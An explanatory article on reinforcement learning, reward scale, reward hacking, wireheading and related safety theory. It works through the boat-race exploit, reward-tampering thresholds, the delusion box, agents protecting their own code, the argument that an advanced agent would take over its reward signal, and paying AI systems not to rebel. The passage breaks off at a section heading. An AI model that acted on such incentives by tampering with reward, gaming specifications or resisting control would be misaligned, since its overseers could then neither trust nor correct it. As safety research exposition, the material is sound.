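# Reward magnitude, exploration and wireheading in reinforcement learning agents

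## Rewards, values, exploration and wireheading explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high total of a number called the reward. Researchers use it to teach programs to play games, to control robots and to improve the answers of language models. The designers decide what earns reward and how much, and the agent has to discover how to get it. But the agent learns from the reward it actually receives, which can be wrong. A bug can inflate it, or the designers can reward something that only resembles what they wanted. The agent's behavior then depends partly on the size of the reward and partly on how the agent tries out unfamiliar actions.

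### States, actions, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. For a cleaning robot, the state might be its position and battery charge. The actions might be to move, vacuum or return to the dock, and the reward might be +1 for every room it finishes and −5 if the battery runs flat. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process if the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and it may be random.

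A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with the later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, which is more than the return from a single immediate reward of 9.

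The value of a state or action is the return the agent can expect from it, whereas a reward is immediate. An empty corridor earns the cleaning robot no reward, but it has a high value if it leads to three dirty rooms. The environment supplies the rewards, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, and most reinforcement learning techniques exist to do this well.

Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. After every step it corrects one entry:

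Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the step size α sets how much of that error the update removes. Suppose the robot is in the hall and its estimate for going to the kitchen is 4. It goes and receives a reward of 2, and the best action in the kitchen has an estimate of 5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The error is therefore 2.5, and the estimate rises from 4 to 4.25. If a faulty sensor had reported a reward of 1,000 instead of 2, the same update would have raised the estimate to 104.05.

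Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to a higher return than expected and lowering the probability of the others. Many train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return, so the critic's errors affect the size of every adjustment.

Neither method checks whether the reward is the right one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, therefore separate two quantities. The observed reward is the number the agent receives and learns from. The true reward is the number it would receive if reward measured exactly what the designers want. Ordinary noise in the observed reward does little lasting harm, because it averages out over many trials. Everitt and colleagues point out that the problem is harder when the observed reward is wrong in the same direction every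 time the agent visits a certain state. More experience then only moves the agent's value estimates closer to a false figure. Those estimates can become excellent forecasts of observed reward while the agent's behaviour is worthless to its designers.

### Why an agent must explore

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can get stuck on a poor one. Suppose it tries two levers once each. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 on average but happens to give nothing this time. The agent will then keep pulling the first lever and never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate of the second. Similarly, Q-learning's estimates converge to the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

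The simplest remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except on a fraction ε of steps, when it picks at random among all n actions. The best-looking action therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/n, and every other action has probability ε/n. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, uses the sizes of the estimates as well as their order:

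P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

The sum runs over all the actions b. T is the temperature, which makes the choice more random when it is high and closer to greedy when it is low. For three actions with estimated values of 5, 4 and 0, the two rules give these probabilities:

| Rule | Action A (value 5) | Action B (value 4) | Action C (value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
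| Softmax, T = 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| Softmax, T = 5 | 45.7% | 37.4% | 16.8% |

Epsilon-greedy gives B and C the same chance, even though B is nearly as good as A, while C might send the robot down the stairs. Softmax avoids this at moderate temperatures, but it is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the estimates become 50, 40 and 0, and at T = 1 the chance of choosing B drops from about one in four to about one in 22,000. The probabilities under epsilon-greedy don't change. A reward is large or small only relative to what it is weighed against, such as a temperature, a penalty or another reward. "Reward scale" means this relative size.

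Exploration wastes steps, and the same random actions that may uncover a better way to do the task may also uncover a place where the reward is wrong.

### Reward hacking and the boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and used the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent higher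 than human players.

The agent had done the task that the score defined. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, which rewards steps along the way to make a hard task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the agent earns the change in some measure of progress, such as distance along the course. Going back then loses the points that going forward earned, so a full circle earns nothing (leaving discounting aside), whereas CoastRunners gave the agent points for every circle.

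This is reward hacking, which means getting high observed reward by behaviour that does not serve the designers' intent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives a formal test for when it is possible. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, an owner wants three rooms cleaned and cares equally about each. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among plans that just list the rooms to clean.

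The reversal returns when random policies are allowed. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 under the second scheme, while a robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0, although the owner prefers the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or if one of them rates all policies equally. A single reversed pair is enough to make them hackable. The proof doesn't establish whether training would ever move an agent from the better policy to the worse one, but it does show that merely omitting details doesn't guarantee that a simplified reward is safe.

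### Reward models and over-optimisation

A program can check whether a chess player has won, but some goals have no obvious formula, such as "cleanliness" (Everitt and colleagues' example) or a helpful answer to a question. The usual workaround is a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements or other data and outputs the reward. In a common version, people compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better, and training adjusts the reward model until it gives the better one a higher reward. The agent then trains on these rewards. OpenAI proposed human feedback as one remedy for the boat race, and thought that a very small amount might have been enough to stop the circling.

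A reward model is still an approximation, learned from a limited set of behaviours. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may lie well outside that set. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. They suggest that learned rewards may be better used as aids to learning than as specifications to optimise, though they acknowledge that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

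In an example with invented numbers, a language model is trained against a reward model, and an answer of n hundred words is really worth 4n − n² to its readers. An answer is then worth 3 at one hundred words, 4 at two hundred, 3 at three hundred and 0 at four hundred. The people who supplied the judgements saw only answers of up to two hundred words, and in that range longer was better. The reward model learned to add 2 for each hundred words, which is roughly right for the answers it was trained on. Early in training, the language model moves from curt replies to full ones, and observed and true reward rise together. Then it begins to pad its answers, and the observed reward climbs to 8 at four hundred words while the true reward falls to 0.

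Over-optimisation means pushing observed reward so far that true reward stops rising or falls. The padding is also reward hacking, but the term over-optimisation emphasises the amount of training, since the same reward model was useful up to two hundred words. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which both rewards rose for a while, then true reward suddenly collapsed while observed reward kept rising. Designers can try to limit over-optimisation with a KL penalty, which reduces the agent's reward as its probabilities move further from those of a reference policy, or by building a quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the single best.

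### Wireheading

In the boat race, the scoring worked as its programmers wrote it. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which from then on reports the maximum reward. The robot doesn't need to plan this, because it may enter the shower by chance while exploring, and ordinary learning is then enough to keep it there. If rewards can never exceed 1 and γ is 0.9, staying in the shower has a value of 10, the highest any state can have, so no amount of cleaning can be worth more.

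Wireheading, or reward tampering, is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces, records or learns its reward. The word comes from experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains through electrodes. Its usage varies between papers. Everitt and colleagues classify the shower example as "sensory error" and reserve "wireheading" for an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel, although their theory treats both as corrupt reward. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses the word more broadly, to also cover an agent that tampers with its own observations or beliefs, for example by editing its memory so that it believes the house is clean. It classifies the boat race separately as specification gaming, where the fault lies in the design of the reward function.

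The two classes are less distinct than their names suggest. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering if the state records the effects of tampering. An agent that tampers anyway would then be exploiting a gap in the specification, much as the boat did.

In the broadest usage of the term, people can be wireheaded too. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, mentions thought experiments in which a powerful system with the goal of making humans happy "wireheads" them with drugs. According to the site, a system that wireheads itself might stop doing anything, or it might act to make sure that nobody interrupts it. Some researchers, including proponents of shard theory, think self-wireheading is unlikely. Shard theory is the hypothesis that training gives an agent many drives tied to particular situations rather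 than a single drive for reward.

### What large and learned rewards might do

The most discussed concern about large rewards is that the agent will seize control of the reward signal, because a big enough reward for tampering exceeds anything the task can offer. A more ordinary concern is that the agent will neglect its other objectives. If a robot receives 100 for each clean room and loses 1 for each vase it breaks, it still gains 1 by breaking 99 vases to clean one more room. Large rewards may also make training unstable. In the Q-learning example, a single reward of 1,000 moved one table entry from 4 to 104. When one neural network produces all the estimates, a jump of that size can also disturb its estimates for other states.

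The evidence on these fears comes from formal theory, experiments with small simulated agents, experiments with neural networks and learned reward models, and observation of language models.

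## What theory says about the size of a reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. This result seems to dissolve the worry about large rewards. A robot that earns 1,000 for each clean room and loses 5,000 for a flat battery should behave exactly like one that earns 1 and loses 5. The proof takes two lines. If c is the positive number, the new return of any run is

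G′ = c·r₁ + γ·c·r₂ + γ²·c·r₃ + … = c·G

Every policy's expected return is therefore c times what it was, and a policy that beat another before still beats it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this change positive linear scaling. It applies to tampering as much as to honest work. If tampering pays a hundred times as much as cleaning, it still does after the designers divide every reward by a thousand. So no reward is large in itself, and size can matter only where something else stays fixed while the rewards grow. (The result also concerns only the best policy. It doesn't cover how training gets there, and a neural network's updates do grow with its rewards.)

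### Adding a constant

Adding the same number k to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task that never ends, because every policy's discounted return changes by the same amount, k + γk + γ²k + … = k / (1 − γ).

Many tasks do end, though, and the agent often influences when. By convention, every reward after the end is 0, so an agent that stops early receives the added constant fewer times than one that continues.

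A robot in a maze receives a reward of −1 on every step until it finds the exit. With γ = 0.9, leaving after five steps gives a return of about −4.1 and never leaving gives −10, so the robot should leave. If the designers add 2 to each of these rewards to make them positive, leaving after five steps gives +4.1 and never leaving gives +10, so the best policy is to stay in the maze forever. Adding 2 on every step after the exit as well would fix this, because both returns would then be 20 higher than they were originally, at 15.9 for leaving and 10 for staying.

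Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that subtracting a constant from every reward can make an agent choose its own death. Their agent knows the true probabilities of its environment and maximises expected reward. Death means that it receives no more observations or rewards, and they show that the agent values this exactly as it would a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action earns some reward. If the designers subtract 1, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, no outcome is better than death, and when every reward is negative the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

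Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, so that an agent would terminate itself once it became competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. They also warn that agents people build may behave differently from the incomputable ones in their analysis. The underlying arithmetic doesn't depend on that idealisation, as the maze shows.

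### Softmax and other fixed weights

Designers usually leave the softmax temperature fixed when they change the size of the rewards. If three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3 and the temperature is 1, the agent chooses them about 9, 24 and 67 per cent of the time. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the values become 10, 20 and 30, and the agent chooses the best action over 99.99 per cent of the time. The softmax formula depends only on the ratio of value to temperature, Q/T, so multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Adding a constant to all three values does not change these probabilities, because the resulting factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula.

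Skalse and colleagues show that exactly two kinds of change to a reward function leave the softmax policy unchanged. One is potential-based shaping, the kind of progress bonus that would have cancelled out over a full circle in the boat race. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Scaling the reward changes the softmax policy except in the trivial case where all actions are equally good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result for softmax policies and shows that a wider class of changes leaves optimal policies unchanged.

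Designers tend to leave other weights fixed besides the temperature. Some algorithms add a weighted bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, and others subtract a weighted KL penalty. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the reward increases tenfold, the agent maximises 10 × reward − 0.1 × KL. This leads to the same policy as maximising reward − 0.01 × KL, so the penalty is effectively a tenth as strong as before.

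### One large reward among small ones

The invariance result also requires that all the rewards grow together. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 a step for ordinary parcels, which is worth 10 in total at γ = 0.9. It can instead take a single immediate prize, after which it earns nothing. It should ignore a prize of 9 and take a prize of 11, but raising the prize to 11,000 wouldn't change its behaviour any further. When outcomes are certain, the size of a reward matters only because it affects how the options rank.

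A larger prize attracts the agent from farther away. If the robot must first go fifty steps without reward, the prize has to exceed about 1,940 to be worth the trip. The same arithmetic applies when the reward is a sum of several objectives, as with the robot that broke 99 vases to clean one more room.

### A large reward at a small probability

When outcomes are uncertain, a large reward can make up for a low chance of success. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey of research problems, describes a hypothetical agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming error that it can exploit for an extremely high reward. The larger that reward is, the less likely the exploit has to be to work before an agent that maximises expected reward should try it.

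Suppose the agent earns 0.9 a step by honest work. If it tries to tamper and succeeds, it gets R on every step from then on. If it fails, it gets nothing ever again. With a success chance of p, honest work is worth 0.9 / (1 − γ) and the attempt is worth pR / (1 − γ). The discounting cancels, so tampering is the better option when

p > 0.9 / R

| Reward per step after successful tampering | Success chance above which tampering pays |
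|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% |

If successful tampering yields a reward of 1 a step, the agent should tamper only when it is fairly sure of succeeding. If it yields 100, a one-in-a-hundred chance is enough. Multiplying both the honest reward and R by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, as the invariance result requires, so the threshold depends on the ratio between them. It is as high as 90 per cent in the first row only because honest work already earns 0.9 a step. With the same R, an agent that is still bad at its task and earns 0.05 a step should tamper whenever its chance of success is above 5 per cent.

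The threshold also depends on how much the agent loses when it fails. If a failed attempt loses it only the reward from one step of work, after which it goes back to work, then at γ = 0.99 the threshold for a reward of 1 falls from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent. For a reward of 100, it falls to about 0.009 per cent. Punishing or stopping an agent that fails can therefore matter as much as limiting the reward it could gain.

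Negative rewards can undo that deterrent. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, honest work yields −0.1 and successful tampering yields 0. If a failed attempt gets the agent switched off, that also yields 0, so attempting to tamper is better than honest work whatever the chance of success.

All of this applies to an agent that knows its options and their odds. A simple Q-learning agent has no useful estimate of the value of tampering until it has tried it by chance, so we can use the thresholds to work out what the agent would gain from tampering, but not whether it would ever discover that gain.

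### What a cap on reward changes

Limiting R, the obvious remedy, makes tampering a worse gamble but does not remove the motive for it. In the example, lowering the maximum reward from 100 to 1 raises the threshold for tampering from a 0.9 per cent chance of success to 90 per cent. An agent with a 95 per cent chance should still tamper, because its expected reward is 0.95 if it tampers and 0.9 if it doesn't.

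*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists capping as one possible remedy and makes much the same distinction. A cap can block strategies with a tiny chance of an extreme payoff, but it doesn't help with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes, because that trick is nearly certain to work and earns no more reward than an ordinary good day of cleaning. A cap of 1 doesn't help with Everitt and colleagues' shower robot either.

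The survey adds that designers may need to cap total reward instead of reward per step. Suppose there is no discounting and the honest job lasts ten steps and yields 9 in total. Tampering yields a capped reward of 1 per step but lasts 1,000 steps, so it is worth 1,000 and the threshold falls back to 0.9 per cent, the same as for a single reward of 1,000. Capping the total at 10 restores the 90 per cent threshold. With discounting, rewards of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 1 / (1 − γ), but that limit rises from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

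Where the cap is applied also matters. If it is in the program that computes the reward, an agent that can rewrite that program can remove it. A cap that the learning algorithm applies to each reward it receives is harder to get around, though an agent that could rewrite the learning algorithm could remove that too.

Errors in a reward model are another reason to cap its rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study language models trained under a KL penalty when the reward contains errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not very rare, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model before training. A policy can do this by giving a tiny probability to outputs with enormous errors, which raises the average reward a lot but barely changes the KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed,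 relaxing the penalty can instead make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. A cap would prevent arbitrarily high reward, but it wouldn't improve the answers that reach the cap. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so their concern is mainly about future sources of reward.

Caps cause problems even when nobody tampers. Unlike rescaling, a cap can change which honest policy is best. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing. The gamble is better because it is worth 1.5 on average, but a cap of 1 reduces that to 0.5 and makes the sure reward better. The agent also can't tell a good result from an excellent one if both are above the cap. Once it has reached a cap on total reward, it has no reason to keep working or to avoid causing damage.

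### Making a reward of 1 more certain

Suppose the intended task already gives the maximum reward of 1 on every step. Tampering can't raise that reward, but the agent can still gain by making it more certain or longer lasting.

If an agent with γ = 0.99 receives a reward of 1 per step, and each step carries a 1 per cent chance of ending the rewards for good, the stream of rewards is worth about 50. Reducing that chance to 0.1 per cent raises the value to about 91, and removing it raises the value to 100. Each improvement adds less than the last, but any reduction in the danger adds some value.

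Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to take control of how it receives its reward. An article in The Conversation about the paper illustrates this with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is, and an agent that reads the number through a camera. The agent learns that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. According to the article, it will then never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 "forevermore". More energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans will damage the camera, so the agent competes with people for all available energy.

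With reward capped at 1, "always some gain" leads to "all the energy there is" only if the agent plans far ahead, loses little reward in the meantime by protecting the camera, and can beat people who try to stop it. The article states the last condition as an assumption and suggests banning agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation. If γ were 0, the agent would care only about its next reward and have no reason to build a fortress for later ones. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness, risk aversion and other proposals, but have concerns about all of them. Their argument doesn't depend on large rewards, so a cap doesn't affect it.

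### The case for and against bounded utilities

The best theoretical argument for a ceiling on reward comes from the thought experiment Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous payment tomorrow. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, so the stranger raises the offer until even a tiny probability of payment makes the deal worthwhile on average. Similarly, if R has no limit in the formula p > 0.9 / R, the threshold can fall below any positive probability the agent assigns, so even a far-fetched scheme for tampering could seem worth trying.

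If rewards have no upper limit, the expected reward may not be finite. For example, if an action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected reward, so the sum is infinite. If rewards are capped at 1 per step, a one-in-a-trillion possibility can add at most a trillionth to the expected reward of each step.

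A hard cap is not the only way to get a ceiling. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from a research organisation, recommends training AI systems to treat resources such as money and computing power as though each extra unit were worth less than the last. Its preferred utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth and α sets how quickly it loses interest in more. Utility gets close to 1 but never reaches it. With α = 0.01 and w in dollars, a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe is worth just under 0.5. A 51 per cent chance of $394 is worth slightly more, so the system prefers the $394. A system that valued resources in proportion to their amount would demand over half the universe.

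This is the break-even calculation applied to an AI system deciding whether to rebel against its developers, and it has the same weakness. The system cooperates only while it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful system might be too sure of success for any payment to work, but hopes that earlier and weaker systems would take the money and reveal their real goals. A reader commenting below Forethought's summary of the report asks whether payment would also remove the warning signs, because such systems would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The worry also applies to reward caps, because an agent that needs a 90 per cent chance of success will make fewer clumsy attempts that its designers could learn from.

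A system that is satisfied by too little money causes a different problem. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or steal for a 99 per cent chance of $10. At α = 0.01, it cooperates. At α = 1, it steals, because either sum is worth almost the maximum to it and stealing is more likely to succeed. At α = 0.000001, it is almost risk-neutral for gambles of around $1,000, and the payment needed to prevent a rebellion rises to about $3.94 million.

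The formula also has a ceiling but no floor, so a small chance of a terrible outcome can dominate the calculation, as a small chance of a vast reward did before. Forethought considers a system that cares only about human welfare and refuses an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because following it would also slightly raise the risk of a hellish future. In the extreme, such a system might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Payment helps if the system expects to be able to use it to soften a catastrophe. If the chance of that were 90 per cent, the system would tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk. The report still advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. Giving a reward a floor as well as a ceiling avoids the problem, because no outcome can then be bad enough to outweigh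 everything else.

Forethought also thinks a system is unlikely to reason its way out of such odd-looking preferences, because an agent with this utility function still maximises expected utility and so avoids the standard traps in which agents with inconsistent preferences lose money. Repetition doesn't change its choices either, because if it rejects each of a set of independent gambles, it rejects the whole set.

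Giving the system these preferences is a separate problem. Forethought distinguishes its proposal from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which makes an agent cautious about return, the score that training uses to update it. A reward cap likewise limits a training score, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a system trained on capped rewards will want only a limited amount of anything else. Designers can train a system on small gambles but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world, so they have to hope that caution about hundreds of dollars carries over. Forethought reports that in initial experiments with language models, caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

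## What theory says about agents that can reach their own reward signal

The tampering thresholds in the previous section assume that the agent already has a way to tamper. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, built one into the agent's environment and worked out which kinds of agent would use it.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through the box, and with each action the agent can send the box a program that changes what comes out. At the start the box changes nothing. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a perfect planner would do.

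A reinforcement learning agent of this kind can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 on every step. Suppose it believes with probability P that the box exists, and expects to earn r̄ per step if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Ring and Orseau make the comparison as unfavourable to the box as they can. If the box turns out not to exist, trying to use it earns nothing and ignoring it earns a perfect 1. The agent still uses the box once

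P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

Even with rewards capped at 1, an agent that averages 0.5 by doing its task as intended will use the box once it is 67 per cent sure the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 will do so at 91 per cent. A more realistic comparison would lower both figures.

Ring and Orseau also consider three agents that don't seek reward. One seeks a goal that depends only on its observations, and it programs the box to show the goal achieved. Another scores points for predicting its observations, so it programs the box to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from output that it wrote itself. The weakness therefore affects any objective that an agent can satisfy by controlling its own observations. (Ring and Orseau offer most of these results as "statements" backed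 by "arguments", not as theorems.)

An agent that has programmed the box may still be harmful if the environment can rewrite its code, because it then has a reason to protect that code. Ring and Orseau study this in a second set-up, using a simple case in which the agent either keeps its original code or turns into a "simpleton" that receives 0. With the box in use, the agent receives 1 on every step on which its code is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The box replaces only the reward in this case, so the agent can still observe threats to its code.

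### The corrupt reward process

In the delusion box, tampering is a deliberate act. Everitt and colleagues, whose robot could wander into the shower by accident, wanted a model that covered mistakes and accidents too. Their corrupt reward process is a Markov decision process in which every state has a true reward, and a corruption function C turns it into the number that the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

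C gives 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and gives the true reward in rooms where the sensor works. Everitt and colleagues score an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards and follows the best policy. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds it might be in.

Their Theorem 11 concerns an agent that cannot rule out any true rewards or any corruption of them. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy.

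The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. A state with a true reward of 0.9 in one world has a true reward of 0.1 in the other, but the corruption function makes the observed reward the same in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other.

Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy earns a true reward of 90 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 90. A policy that earns 70 in the original world has a regret of 20 there, but it earns 30 in the mirror world, where its regret is 60. For any policy, the two regrets add to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more.

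So suspecting that its reward is corrupt doesn't help the robot by itself. It could leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but its observations fit equally well with a world in which the cake reward is corrupt and the shower reward is correct. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they let observed and true reward be completely unrelated. The theorem is useful because it shows that any safeguard must rest on an assumption about how corruption is limited.

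Theorem 16 adds the assumptions that only a few states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. These sound reasonable but may not be enough to prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues compare an ordinary agent with a more careful one, which tries to maximise true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence about it. They show that in some problems that meet these assumptions, both agents have a regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, each agent loses 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

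To see why, imagine the careful agent can move freely between ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It visits them all and settles in the one its prior beliefs favour, say the one showing 1. A second world could produce the same observations even though the state showing 1 is really worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two states are corrupt, so the assumptions still hold. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so in the second it settles in the same state and earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.

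This is a worst case, and an agent with accurate prior beliefs about which states are corrupt could do well. Picking at random among the states that look good also gives a better guarantee under similar assumptions. But the careful agent ended up in the wrong state even though it wasn't seeking a high reading, so treating reward as information is not enough to make an agent safe.

### The assumptions behind a deliberate takeover

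Cohen and colleagues start from a similar gap in the evidence but reach a stronger conclusion. In their example of the magic box that displays how good the world is, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. No observation can refute the camera hypothesis, because all the agent's information about reward arrives through the camera. The agent could test the two hypotheses by holding up a card with a 1 on it to the camera. It would then receive a reward of 1 whatever the box displayed, and would have a reason to control the camera from then on.

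The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes running experiments when they are worth the cost.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the signal itself.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
- Some available course of action would give it control of the signal.
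- It can beat people who try to stop it.

The most contested assumption is that the agent forms hypotheses about its reward and then plans to maximise it, because a network trained with reward may do neither. Turner's objection, discussed below, targets this assumption. The assumption about bias is also disputable, since nobody knows which hypothesis a trained network would be biased towards. Whether the agent could seize control of the signal depends heavily on what its designers let it do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, an article about the paper, accepts that the argument doesn't cover simple systems with restricted actions, but notes that internet access could allow many complex actions.

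### When the agent can influence what its reward becomes

If people's feedback is still changing a learned reward function while the agent acts, the agent can also raise its future reward by influencing that feedback.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so that goal yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1. How far the child can manipulate its goal depends on what the parents would say.

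| What the parents would say | What the child changes by choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Possibly the answer, but not its odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this | The goal itself | Riggable |

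Learning is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. It is unriggable if the agent's policy doesn't affect the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why it isn't enough for learning to be unriggable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns reward if its side loses. The chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is 50 per cent whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

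Riggable learning can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse than an alternative under every reward function it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet both reward functions give a higher score for asking the father, since that avoids the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that learning is riggable exactly when some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to sacrifice reward in this way.

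They also trained Q-learning agents in a small grid based on the example. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, its reward was an even mix of the two goals, so it learned to go straight to the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own reward function (half of 10, minus 0.1 for taking a step) but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward by what would have happened without the agent's influence. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write it itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that the person would have written if they had never switched it on, forging the message achieves nothing. The agent then has to estimate what would have happened, and the designers have to define the process precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues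 warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem because the ability to correct mistakes is a main attraction of learning from people.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

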